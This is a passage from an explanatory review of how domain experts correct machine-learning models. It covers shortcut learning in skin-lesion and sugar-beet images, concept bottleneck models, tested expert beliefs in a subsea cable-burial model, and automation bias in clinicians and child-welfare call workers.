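A program, not a dermatologist, marked the patches. It divided each image into segments and picked out those whose colour differed substantially from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This saved a great deal of work, but the marks reflect a person's knowledge only as well as the rule does. On patients with darker skin, the rule could mark skin that the network needs in order to classify the lesion.

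### Plant scientists and the sugar beet leaves

Schramowski and colleagues came closer to having an expert in the loop. They worked with plant scientists on a fungal disease of sugar beet, using images of leaf discs on agar, a nutrient gel. The images recorded many wavelengths, including some that people can't see. A network classified the samples as healthy or infected with 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups). That accuracy was suspiciously high, because only about half of the infected samples had visible symptoms.

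Heat maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the gel under the leaves, which reflected light differently when the leaves were infected. This shortcut worked in the laboratory but would be useless in a field. A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heat maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The team applied this rule to every image, using a version of the loss from Ross and colleagues that penalises reliance on the background at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. The rule came from a real expert, but the team simulated the repeated exchanges between her and the network.

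After retraining, the network relied on the leaf and often on the disease spots, and its accuracy fell to 95%. As with the asthma term in the pneumonia model, some fall was likely even if the correction was right, because the gel in the test images still predicted the correct label. To get a better test, the team replaced the gel in those images with a uniform value. With the average of the background, the original network was 81% accurate and the corrected one 87%. With the average of the whole image, the original fell to 50%, which is chance, and the corrected one scored 82%.

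The correction helped in both tests, but how much it helped depended heavily on what replaced the gel. It did not work on ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, where the team tried several settings but never got the network to ignore the background completely.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The physiologist could object to the gel because the heat map highlighted it. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reliably highlight such shortcuts. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images with one label. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched its answer to that label more than 85% of the time. They compared the faulty networks with normal ones, whose answers switched this way less than 10% of the time.

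When the researchers knew about a tag and looked at images that contained it, the faulty network's heat maps highlighted the tag. On images without the tag, the heat maps did not reveal the fault. The heat maps worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. They also highlighted the tag in normal networks that did not rely on it.

An expert who trusts a false alarm may waste time marking something the network already ignores. Missing a real shortcut is worse, and the penalty could make that more likely. The penalty trains the network to produce a small gradient or importance score for the marked region, so a heat map that no longer highlights the region is weak evidence that the network has stopped using it. Better evidence comes from changing the region and checking whether the prediction changes, as Schramowski and colleagues did with the gel.

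Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With no explanation, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. Among participants who had not been warned to look for a shortcut, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, still short of a rejection. Among those who had been warned, only one method lowered it to 2. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so the user must already suspect that concept.

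About half of these participants had trained a machine learning model, but they were not experts examining images from their own field. A dermatologist may do better, since she knows at once that a plaster is irrelevant. The ISIC patches are also easier to find than the hardest shortcuts in the study. Half of the benign images contain a patch, so anyone who looks through a few dozen heat maps will see patches highlighted. A dermatologist's knowledge would help much less with a difference in lighting or focus, which affects the whole image and leaves no region to mark.

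Researchers disagree about how well explanations expose unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure this and argued that some explanations may expose them. Ross and colleagues had already suggested a method that does not require the expert to guess the shortcut in advance. They train one network, then train a second that is penalised for relying on the inputs the first used most. After several rounds, an expert compares the networks and picks the one that bases its answers on the most sensible inputs. On simple images with two valid rules, the method found both rules, and further rounds produced no other accurate networks. For skin lesions, the first network might use the patch and the second the lesion, and a dermatologist would only have to recognise which network used the lesion.

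### The cost of marking images

In the same simple images, Ross and colleagues needed marks on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch rules. At a minute per image, a dermatologist would need nearly 17 hours to mark that many. But 50 marked examples were enough when every batch of training images included some of them. The expert's workload therefore depends partly on how the engineers use the marks. A rule such as "ignore the background" can also replace thousands of marks when it holds for every image.

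Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many corrections a network will need, and that experts do not always know the right reasons for a prediction. Despite these limits, industry has taken an interest through ITEA's *EXPLAIN*, a European project led by the engineering company ABB and due to run from May 2022 to May 2025. The project aimed to have domain experts give feedback on explanations during training and then check the finished model for misleading patterns.

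### Correcting a concept instead of a region

A mark can tell the network where not to look, but a dermatologist may want to say that it misjudged what it saw. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that let her do this. A concept bottleneck model has the form

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The first part, $g$, turns the image $x$ into values for concepts that experts have chosen, such as "irregular border". The second part, $f$, predicts the diagnosis from those values alone. The expert can overwrite a value from $g$, and $f$ then recalculates the diagnosis.

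Suppose $g$ gives a lesion 0.2 for "irregular border" and 0.7 for "several colours", and $f$ calculates the log-odds of cancer as

$$-3 + 3\,(\text{border}) + 2\,(\text{colours}).$$

The result is $-1$, or a 27% probability of cancer. A dermatologist who sees that the border is clearly irregular changes 0.2 to 1, which raises the log-odds to 1.4 and the probability to 80%. She has corrected this patient's prediction without retraining the model, so the next patient's prediction will come from the same $g$ and $f$.

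Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The better versions had a typical error of 0.42, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Correcting two concepts lowered the error to about 0.3. But the corrections came from the data set's labels, whereas a real radiologist would sometimes make mistakes.

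Someone also has to label every concept in the training images. Koh and colleagues reply that these labels can reduce the number of images needed. On the knee X-rays, one version of their model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data.

Concepts may also offer some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one type of scenery in training and another in the test. An ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, compared with 48% for the best concept models. Many species share concepts such as wing colour, so each appeared against many backgrounds in training. Concepts would give less protection against the ISIC patches, because the patches appear only with benign lesions. If irregular borders are rarer among benign lesions, a patch also predicts a smooth border, and $g$ could learn to rely on the patch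 even if $f$ looked sensible.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) reports that post hoc explanations of these models suggested their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images, although those explanations have the weaknesses that Adebayo and colleagues found.

Another problem is leakage, the subject of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). When engineers train $g$ and $f$ together, the value for "irregular border" can also contain information about the diagnosis that is unrelated to borders. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes this to ordinary training, which makes each internal value predict its concept but does not limit what else the value contains. The paper's alternative also predicts the value from the concept, which leaves less room for other information. Engineers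 can also train $f$ separately on the true concept labels so that it never learns to use the extra information, but $g$ can still use a patch to judge the border.

### Tests with people

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave a concept bottleneck model to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. It used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could change the concepts' values with sliders.

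Seven of the 12 participants made a total of 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. The changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts, but they did not improve the model's diagnoses. Participants who made changes were right on 78.6% of images, and those who made none were right on 78.0%. With so few people, the study could not have detected a modest benefit. It also had no group working without the model, so it cannot show whether the model helped.

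Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighed the concepts differently from the doctors. If so, a doctor can correct the border and still get a wrong diagnosis, because the error is in $f$. In the invented example, $f$ is a short sum that a doctor could read and edit, like the pneumonia model. In this study it was a small neural network, so she could only move the sliders and see how the diagnosis changed.

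In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran much larger tests, with 705 members of the public instead of experts. Some judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and others judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight.

| Help from the model | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
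|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could change | 83% | 83% |

The three groups with help did not differ reliably from one another on either task. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When the researchers excluded them, the group's accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, just enough to be statistically significantly higher than that of people who saw only the model's answer. The people who used the feature may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gain, because excluding the same kind of participant made no difference on emails.

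People tended to change the right things. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. They still left two-thirds of the wrong concepts in place, even though the researchers had chosen photographs that clearly showed every feature. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", were more open to interpretation, and changing them did not make people more accurate. The irregularity of a lesion's border is also a matter of degree, so dermatologists who correct the model on it may benefit less than the sparrow results suggest.

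## Subsea cable burial, where engineers' beliefs were tested before the model used them

A dermatologist can correct an image model only after it has made a mistake. Engineers often know something relevant before training starts, for instance that a chemical reaction neither creates nor destroys mass, or that dense soil resists a machine more than loose soil does. Informed machine learning uses such explicit knowledge alongside data. Conservation of mass is a law of physics, but the claim about soil is plausible but less certain. When researchers used records from one wind farm to test whether denser soil strains a machine that buries power cables at sea, the results were inconsistent.

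### Where knowledge can enter a model

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) gives a widely used classification of knowledge that exists before learning begins, is separate from the data and enters the learning process explicitly. Recent reviews such as *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) still build on it.

Engineers' knowledge can enter a model through the training data, as when they simulate city streets in different weather to train a self-driving car. It can also shape the model's structure, which limits the functions the algorithm can learn, or the loss function, which penalizes some of those functions more than others. Engineers can also check the output after training and discard or flag any prediction that contradicts what they know.

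The choice matters most when the knowledge may be wrong. If a model's structure enforces a false rule, no amount of data can overrule it. A penalty in the loss is more forgiving, because strong evidence can outweigh it. Von Rueden and colleagues write the loss with such a penalty as

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \Big( \lambda_l \sum_i L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda_r R(f) + \lambda_k L_k\big(f(x_i), x_i\big) \Big).$$

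The first term is the usual loss, and $R(f)$ penalizes needlessly complicated functions. The new term, $L_k$, measures how far the predictions violate the prior knowledge, and $\lambda_k$ sets its weight.

Take a model that predicts the density of water in a lake. Lighter water floats on denser water, so the density at a depth $d_1$ cannot exceed the density at a greater depth $d_2$. One suitable penalty is

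$$L_k = \max\big(0,\ \hat\rho(d_1) - \hat\rho(d_2)\big),$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the predicted density. If the model predicts 999.9 kg per cubic metre at 5 metres and 999.6 at 10 metres, the penalty is 0.3. If it predicts them the other way round, the penalty is zero. Nobody has to measure the density at either depth to calculate this, so the penalty can guide the model where there are no samples. It applies to the model's answers, unlike the penalties on explanations that researchers tried on skin images, which apply to the reasons for an answer.

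An expert's experience can also take the form of an inequality. Von Rueden and colleagues give the example of a cancer surgeon who has seen that larger tumours tend to come with more affected lymph nodes. They define knowledge as validated information, but accept that a group of experienced specialists can validate it implicitly, without a formal study. The algorithm then enforces the surgeon's experience in the same way as the physics of the lake, and whether it should depends on how often experienced specialists are wrong.

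### How a vehicle buries a cable

In *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026) checked experts' beliefs against data before letting a model use those beliefs. They studied a remotely operated vehicle that buries the cables between offshore wind turbines. Swords at the front of the vehicle shoot water into the seabed until the soil behaves like a fluid. About 15 metres behind them, a cable guide pushes the cable down to the required depth.

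Driving faster shortens the job but leaves less time to form the trench, which can raise the load on the guide. If the force on the cable passes a safety limit, the guide retracts to protect the cable. The cable may then lie too shallow, and the crew has to make a costly second pass over the partly buried cable. Scaramuzza and Tamburri describe errors in this field as expensive and occasionally life-threatening, although the load surges they wanted to predict mainly threaten the cable.

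Before a project, geotechnical engineers use a fixed physical model to choose a cautious starting speed. During the work, engineers adjust the speed using a dashboard that can lag by up to 15 minutes in the office. In one comparison, actual productivity was 56% higher than the engineers' model had predicted. Crews may therefore have been giving up speed for little benefit, but nobody had tested which conditions caused the surges.

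### What the experts believed

Scaramuzza and Tamburri asked four domain experts what raises the load on the guide and collected seven beliefs. They tested these beliefs on two projects. Kaskasi II had 42 cables in mostly sandy soil, and South Fork Wind had 11 cables in harder and more varied soil.

| Believed cause of a surge | Expected reason | Kaskasi II | South Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The guide scrapes the side of the trench | Untestable | No result reported |
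| Increasing burial depth | The guide pushes the cable deeper | Confirmed | Confirmed, stronger |
| Increasing speed | Less time to form the trench | Unsupported | No result reported |
| Unsteady instrument loads | Loads stay stable in stable conditions | Confirmed, less stable | Confirmed, more consistent |
| Dense or cohesive soil | More resistance | Inconsistent | One misleading effect; a consistent one in combination with boulders |
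| Raised swords | Less soil loosened ahead of the guide | Untestable | No result reported |
| Boulders | Sudden resistance | Untestable | No consistent effect alone |

Interviews make it easy to collect experts' beliefs but are a poor way to check them. *Exploring the Role of Domain Experts* (Hoogland, Schuur and colleagues, 2021) describes sessions with Dutch road inspectors about a model that picks out vehicles likely to break transport law. On the inspectors' advice, the data scientists added information on maintenance and overloading, which slightly improved the model. In the last session, three inspectors judged eight vehicles and then saw the model's predictions. Five of the predictions were confident errors, and the inspectors agreed with all of them.

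Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the five vehicles may have been risky even though the recorded inspection found no violation. Alternatively, the inspectors may have been wrong about what a risky vehicle looks like, and the model, which was trained on past inspections, may have reproduced their mistake. Asking the inspectors again could not show which explanation was right.

### How a belief became a number

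To test a belief about trenching, Scaramuzza and Tamburri turned it into a measurement that a model could use. This required careful timing, because the swords disturb a patch of seabed well before the guide reaches it. At a typical speed of 250 metres an hour, the delay is

$$\frac{250\ \text{m/h}}{60\ \text{min/h}} \approx 4.17\ \text{m/min}, \qquad \frac{15\ \text{m}}{4.17\ \text{m/min}} \approx 3.6\ \text{min}.$$

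That is 216 seconds. Because the vehicle's sensors record once a second, the relevant reading from the swords may be more than 200 rows earlier in the data than the surge it helps explain. The delay changes with speed, falling to 3 minutes at 300 metres an hour.

Each belief became an entry in a settings file. The entry specified a sensor reading, a period before the present, and a calculation over that period, such as the average or variance. Marine and geotechnical engineers could change an entry without editing the program. In ordinary feature engineering, a developer uses expertise to choose or construct a model's inputs. Von Rueden and colleagues do not count this as informed machine learning, because the knowledge becomes entangled with the model's design. The settings file avoids much of that entanglement by keeping each belief visible and separate.

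Scaramuzza and Tamburri calculated how much of the guide's depth each soil layer occupied and put the result directly into the data. If the guide is 1.5 metres deep and a layer runs from 0.5 to 1.1 metres, that layer's share is 40%. Because this is arithmetic, they treated it differently from the belief that a dense layer causes surges, which needs to be tested against them.

The team also had to clean the records. Some sensors reported depth and others elevation, which run in opposite directions. Confusing the two would reverse the apparent effect of going deeper, and the test depended on the direction of each effect. The daily reports were too coarse to show exactly when trenching took place. For one cable, they gave a period of nearly three hours, but trenching had started many minutes into it, so the team used the vehicle's progress along the route to find when it was working.

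The model also needed examples of surges. The load rarely reached the limit at which the guide retracts, so Scaramuzza and Tamburri defined a peak relative to nearby readings. They labelled a moment as a peak if the load $F$ satisfied

$$F(t) > \mu + k\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the load over a window of time. They chose $k$ and the windows by trial, settling on 2.5 for windows of 10 and 20 minutes and 3 for a window of 30 seconds. If the average load is 10 units and the standard deviation is 2, the longer windows count anything above 15 as a peak. A load that stays high without changing much would not count, even if it was close to the limit. The model therefore predicts sudden rises, and the study does not report how many of them would have led to a retraction or a second pass.

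The model was a logistic regression, in which each input's coefficient is the change in the log-odds of a peak when that input rises by one unit. For burial depth, the input was the change in the guide's elevation over one second, which is negative when the guide moves down. If the experts were right, its coefficient should also be negative. Suppose the coefficient is $-2$ per centimetre and the probability of a peak is 5%. A drop of half a centimetre then raises the log-odds by 1 and the probability to about 12.5%.

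Scaramuzza and Tamburri fitted the coefficients separately for each cable and again for all the cables up to that point. A belief could enter the model only if its coefficient had the expected sign and stayed stable from cable to cable. They recorded the beliefs before fitting anything, which kept them from inventing an explanation to match a result. But they set no numerical threshold for stability and used no formal significance tests, so they decided by reading the graphs.

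### Which beliefs entered the model

The belief about burial depth passed the test easily. The coefficient for depth was negative on the individual cables and became more strongly negative as data from more cables were added.

The case for the belief about unsteady loads was less clear. Scaramuzza and Tamburri measured how much the load on the guide had varied from 100 to 70 seconds earlier. More variation usually went with a higher chance of a peak, but a few cables accounted for most of the effect. They accepted the belief because the coefficient was mostly positive, which is a looser standard than their rule seems to require.

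Silt and clay seemed to raise the risk, but the coefficients for soil layers were inconsistent. The beliefs about steering, raised swords and boulders could not be tested at Kaskasi II because the sand was uniform and free of boulders, and crews had no need to steer around trouble or lift the swords. All three were left out of the model, just as a false belief would have been, although the data contained no evidence against them. As a result, a model built at a site without boulders cannot be used to warn crews about boulders at another site.

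The result for speed was the most surprising. Scaramuzza and Tamburri tested changes in speed over the last 3 seconds, and changes between 60 and 36 seconds earlier. Both coefficients were close to zero and shrank as the data grew. They describe this as refuting a widely held belief, but their own calculation of the delay casts doubt on this. If extra speed does harm by giving the swords less time to loosen the soil, the load should rise when the guide reaches that soil, about 216 seconds later. The longer test went back only 60 seconds, which would be enough only if the vehicle moved at 900 metres an hour or more. The data may still contain an effect of speed at a longer delay.

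### How caution can hide a cause

Scaramuzza and Tamburri offer another explanation for the missing effect. Crews speed up when conditions are easy or after adjusting the water jets, so the logs contain few cases of fast driving in conditions where speed would cause a surge.

When a crew slows down in harder soil, its caution can completely hide the effect of speed. Suppose, as an invented example, that every extra 50 metres an hour adds 1 to the log-odds of a peak, and so does every step up in soil hardness. A careful crew slows down by 50 metres an hour for each step. The two effects cancel, so the log-odds never change, and a regression on speed alone gives a coefficient of zero. If a manager concluded that speed was harmless and told the crew to stop slowing down, peaks would become more likely in harder soil.

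Adding soil hardness to the regression would not solve this, because in these logs speed and hardness always change together. The regression can separate their effects only if crews sometimes drive at different speeds through similar soil. The crews' actions shaped the data here, just as intensive care made asthma look protective in the pneumonia records.

Scaramuzza and Tamburri's rule, which admits only stable coefficients, will therefore tend to leave out the dangers that operators already manage well. That does little harm while the same operators stay in charge, but it could be dangerous if an automatic controller with no term for speed replaced them. Scaramuzza and Tamburri did not test whether crews' caution explains their result, and they kept speed available for further exploration. Three explanations remain open. The simplest is that speed matters little within the range crews normally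 use.

### What the second site added

At South Fork, the effect of burial depth was stable and grew stronger, and the effect of unsteady loads was more consistent than at Kaskasi II. This is good evidence that neither relationship depends on sandy soil. It is weaker evidence that the model works at South Fork, because Scaramuzza and Tamburri report coefficients for that site but no AUC or false-alarm rate.

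The site also had boulders. The likelihood of boulders did not predict peaks by itself, but peaks were more likely when boulders were likely and the guide was passing through a dense layer of gravelly sand. This is physically plausible, and one of the seven beliefs was already about boulders. However, Scaramuzza and Tamburri found the combination by searching the South Fork data, so confirming it would require data from a third site.

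The most useful result for safety concerned a layer of very dense sand that appeared to lower the risk of a peak substantially. Anyone who trusted the coefficient might have told crews that they could safely speed up there. The effect made little physical sense, so Scaramuzza and Tamburri examined the cable that produced it. They concluded that the effect was spurious, partly because the shares of the soil layers add up to one, so more of one layer always means less of the others, and partly because of the boundaries between phases of the work. They argue that an opaque network would have learned the pattern without anyone noticing, though they did not train one to test this.

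The check worked because the coefficient contradicted what the researchers expected. A spurious coefficient in the expected direction would have seemed to confirm their belief, and the rule would not have prompted anyone to examine it. To catch such an error, someone would have to inspect the evidence for expected results as closely as for surprising ones.

### How much the beliefs improved the warnings

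With the confirmed beliefs included, the model had an AUC of 0.84 and, according to Scaramuzza and Tamburri, could warn of peaks up to three minutes ahead. They tested it on each new cable after training it on earlier ones. The program is only 32 kilobytes, so it can run on a small processor in the vehicle without waiting for the dashboard. It caught the same share of peaks as a similar model that used raw sensor readings, with about half as many false alarms.

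The comparison omits several numbers an operator would want. The study gives the AUC of the simpler model only as "lower". It reports neither the share of peaks the models caught nor the original rate of false alarms, so the halving could mean a drop from 40 false alarms a day to 20, or from 2 to 1. It also doesn't show how accuracy changes with the length of the warning. The three-minute figure is based on the delay between the swords and the guide, but none of the listed inputs goes back further than 100 seconds.

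The comparison also doesn't show whether testing the beliefs was worthwhile, because it compares a model with the confirmed beliefs to a model with none. A third model, with every belief the team could encode, would have shown what the testing added. If that model had done as well as the one with only confirmed beliefs, the benefit would have come from the experts' ideas about what to measure, and the testing would have mattered mainly for keeping misleading rules away from operators.

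Scaramuzza and Tamburri also estimate that the model's advice on speed would reduce non-productive time by 11%. They call this figure indicative because they obtained it by replaying the advice against recorded projects, which cannot show what the load would have been if the crew had driven faster. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, since speed did not qualify for the model and the paper does not explain how a model without speed produces a recommended speed.

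### When prior knowledge helps, and when it does harm

Chemical engineers often start from firmer knowledge than the trenching experts had. They build hybrid models, which combine physical equations with a learned component. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) describes two ways to do this, in which the learned component either estimates an unknown relationship or corrects the equations' errors.

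In *Demystifying and Debunking ML Part 4* (Stitt, Emerson and colleagues, 2026), engineers from the chemicals company Johnson Matthey write that, in their own work, hybrid models have needed 80% to 90% less data than models built from data alone. They warn that the physical part of a hybrid model must be as correct as possible, because overcoming a mistake there takes a great deal of data. They are summarizing their experience and give no controlled comparison.

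Hybrid models can also lose less accuracy than models without physics when conditions fall outside the training data. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) cites a test in which researchers trained models on production runs with a low product concentration and evaluated them on runs with a high one. The hybrid model's error rose by 5% to 10%, compared with 50% to 80% for the models without physics.

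Slightly wrong knowledge can still be useful if the model does not have to follow it too closely. In *Modeling Batch Crystallization under Uncertainty Using Physics-informed Machine Learning*, Nai, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated the production of paracetamol crystals and trained a network with a penalty for departing from physical equations whose solubility curve was wrong by 10%. They varied the penalty's weight, which corresponds to $\lambda_k$ above. With 60 training runs, a moderate weight reduced the test error by more than a factor of ten compared with data alone. Heavier weights raised the error again because the network followed the faulty curve too closely.

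With ten runs or fewer, the penalty made little difference at any weight, which fits poorly with the hope that knowledge helps most when data are scarce. The penalty may have had little effect because the network had to learn the constants in the equations from the same few runs. The study used only simulated data, so Nai and colleagues knew exactly how wrong the curve was. An engineer with a real plant would have to choose the weight without knowing that.

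*Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. Its models outperformed models trained on data alone in 35 of 36 conditions, despite receiving deliberately corrupted knowledge. They kept their advantage even with half of the knowledge deleted at random. But the corruptions were random, and the shifted values erred independently in either direction, so their errors could partly cancel out. Experts who learned the same trade from one another are likely to be wrong in the same direction, as all four trenching experts might be about speed, and those errors would not cancel out.

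Other studies report benefits that depend on the knowledge being correct. *Physics-informed learning under mixing* (2025) proves that a model can learn faster from data when its physical knowledge is accurate. *SEANN* (2025) found that outside knowledge kept a network's performance steadier as the data became noisier, provided the knowledge described the relationships correctly.

The evidence for guessed rules is worse. In *SciML in the Wild* (2026), Anand, Joshi and colleagues forecast economic indicators for 23 countries and gave some models simple assumptions about how debt, growth and inflation affect each other. In the closest comparison, a flexible model of change over time did better in 18 of the 23 countries than the same model with a guessed formula added. However, most of the models forecast worse than simply predicting the average, so the study provides little evidence about guessed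 rules in a model that otherwise works.

Correct physics does not guarantee good decisions either. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an industrial chemical, and trained models to find its most profitable settings. Their hybrid models had the correct mass balances but used neural networks for the reaction rates. The typical error on held-out data was about 2%, and 20 networks trained from different random starts gave almost identical predictions. Yet some of the resulting settings would have earned about 30% less than the best possible profit. Models without physics had errors of about 5%, and in the worst case their settings would have earned over 50% less than the best possible profit.

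The hybrid models predicted the concentrations in the reactor well but got the underlying reaction rates wrong. An optimiser selects the settings with the highest predicted profit, so it tends to select settings where the model overestimates profit. Dake and colleagues solved the problem with more specific knowledge. They supplied the correct mathematical form of the reaction rates and fitted only its constants, which required about 0.25% of the data. Even with 1% measurement noise, the recommended settings lost only 1.28% of the profit.

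A trenching model that recommends speeds could fail in the same way, predicting peaks well at the speeds crews chose but giving bad advice about speeds they avoided. Dake and colleagues want developers to show that a model can find the known best settings of a simulated plant before trying it on a real one. Scaramuzza and Tamburri had no simulated seabed with known best settings and propose a controlled field trial instead. If crews in that trial deliberately drove at different speeds through similar soil, within safe limits, the results could test both the model's advice and the experts' belief that speed causes surges.

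## Whether clinicians and caseworkers notice when a model is wrong

The engineers who bury subsea cables could check a belief against the records of a whole wind farm before a model used it. A hospital physician or child-welfare worker has much less time to decide whether to act on a prediction about one patient or family. Their review reduces errors only if they reject wrong predictions far more often than right ones.

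### Biased predictions about respiratory failure

In 2022 and 2023, a University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure (sudden lung failure). They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

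Every clinician judged two cases without a model and six with one. For three of the six, the predictions came from an ordinary model, and for the other three they came from a model the team had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

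Adding the team's estimated changes to the clinicians' unaided accuracy gives these results:

| Predictions | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| From the ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| From a biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without heat maps, a biased prediction lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as an ordinary one raised it. At those rates, a model that was biased for one patient in five would produce no net gain in accuracy.

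The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so a useful effect is still possible, but the experiment does not justify a hospital's relying on heat maps as a safeguard.

Highlighted bones in a chest X-ray are harder to interpret than a highlighted sticking plaster beside a mole. The clinician has to realise that bone density indicates age, and that the model may be using age instead of signs of pneumonia. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, so they had no reason to look for this.

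### Two ways to trust a system too much

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias: errors of omission, in which a clinician overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which she acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a system after seeing it make mistakes, even though it is more accurate than they are. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) concludes that domain experts tend either to over-rely on AI systems or to refuse them, and that explanations have done little to help in practice.

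Experience only partly protects people from missing a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

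| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions also improve accuracy. A fairer comparison would be with radiologists who received no suggestion.

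### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave false scores to people deciding whether to investigate child abuse, something researchers can't ethically do on purpose.

Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. A program calculated the score from public records about the people involved. One model estimated the chance that a child would later have to leave home, and another estimated the chance of a further report about that child. The screen displayed the highest score from either model for any child in the family. If a child's score from the first model was 18 or more, the screen marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

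The fault made some database queries return zeros in place of the true values, so a family with a history of contact with the agency could be scored as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to change whether the call carried the mandatory mark.

The workers paid attention to the tool. Of the calls that qualified for the mandatory mark under the recalculated scores, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. But they investigated only 66% of the calls that actually showed the mark on screen, and 57% of those that showed it by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken marks, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

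The difference was larger when scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations of underscored calls led the county to open a case and provide services, compared with 15% for the rest. The workers were picking out families who needed help, rather than investigating more calls out of general caution.

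Workers were worse at recognising scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated these scores much as they treated correct ones.

### What the call workers knew that the model did not

The workers had heard the caller's account, which the models never used. They could also open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. Because they had screened calls before the tool existed, they knew how to read those records without a score.

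A worker with these advantages could go against a wrong score without noticing the fault. Suppose she read in the records that a family had been investigated three times, decided that the new report was serious, and then saw a score of 12. She would probably investigate anyway, perhaps thinking that the model weighed things differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues show that workers' decisions departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones, but not that anyone realised the scores were wrong. The screen displayed none of the values behind a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if it had, but also that they might have trusted the displayed values and stopped opening the records.

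This is the strongest field evidence that experts can protect people from a faulty model, but it has limits. The comparison treats the recalculated score as correct, but that score is also a prediction. The county learned which families needed services only when it investigated, so nobody knows how many families the workers missed.

The Michigan clinicians also had independent information, including the X-ray itself, but biased predictions still misled them. One likely reason for the difference is that call workers could look up the facts the program had got wrong, whereas the clinicians had only ambiguous findings to set against the prediction. The studies also asked different questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones, while the Michigan team asked whether wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate than they were alone.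 Both effects can occur in the same people. The workers still investigated 57% of the calls with a mistaken mandatory mark, and they might have investigated fewer if the screen had shown no score.

### How review can add errors

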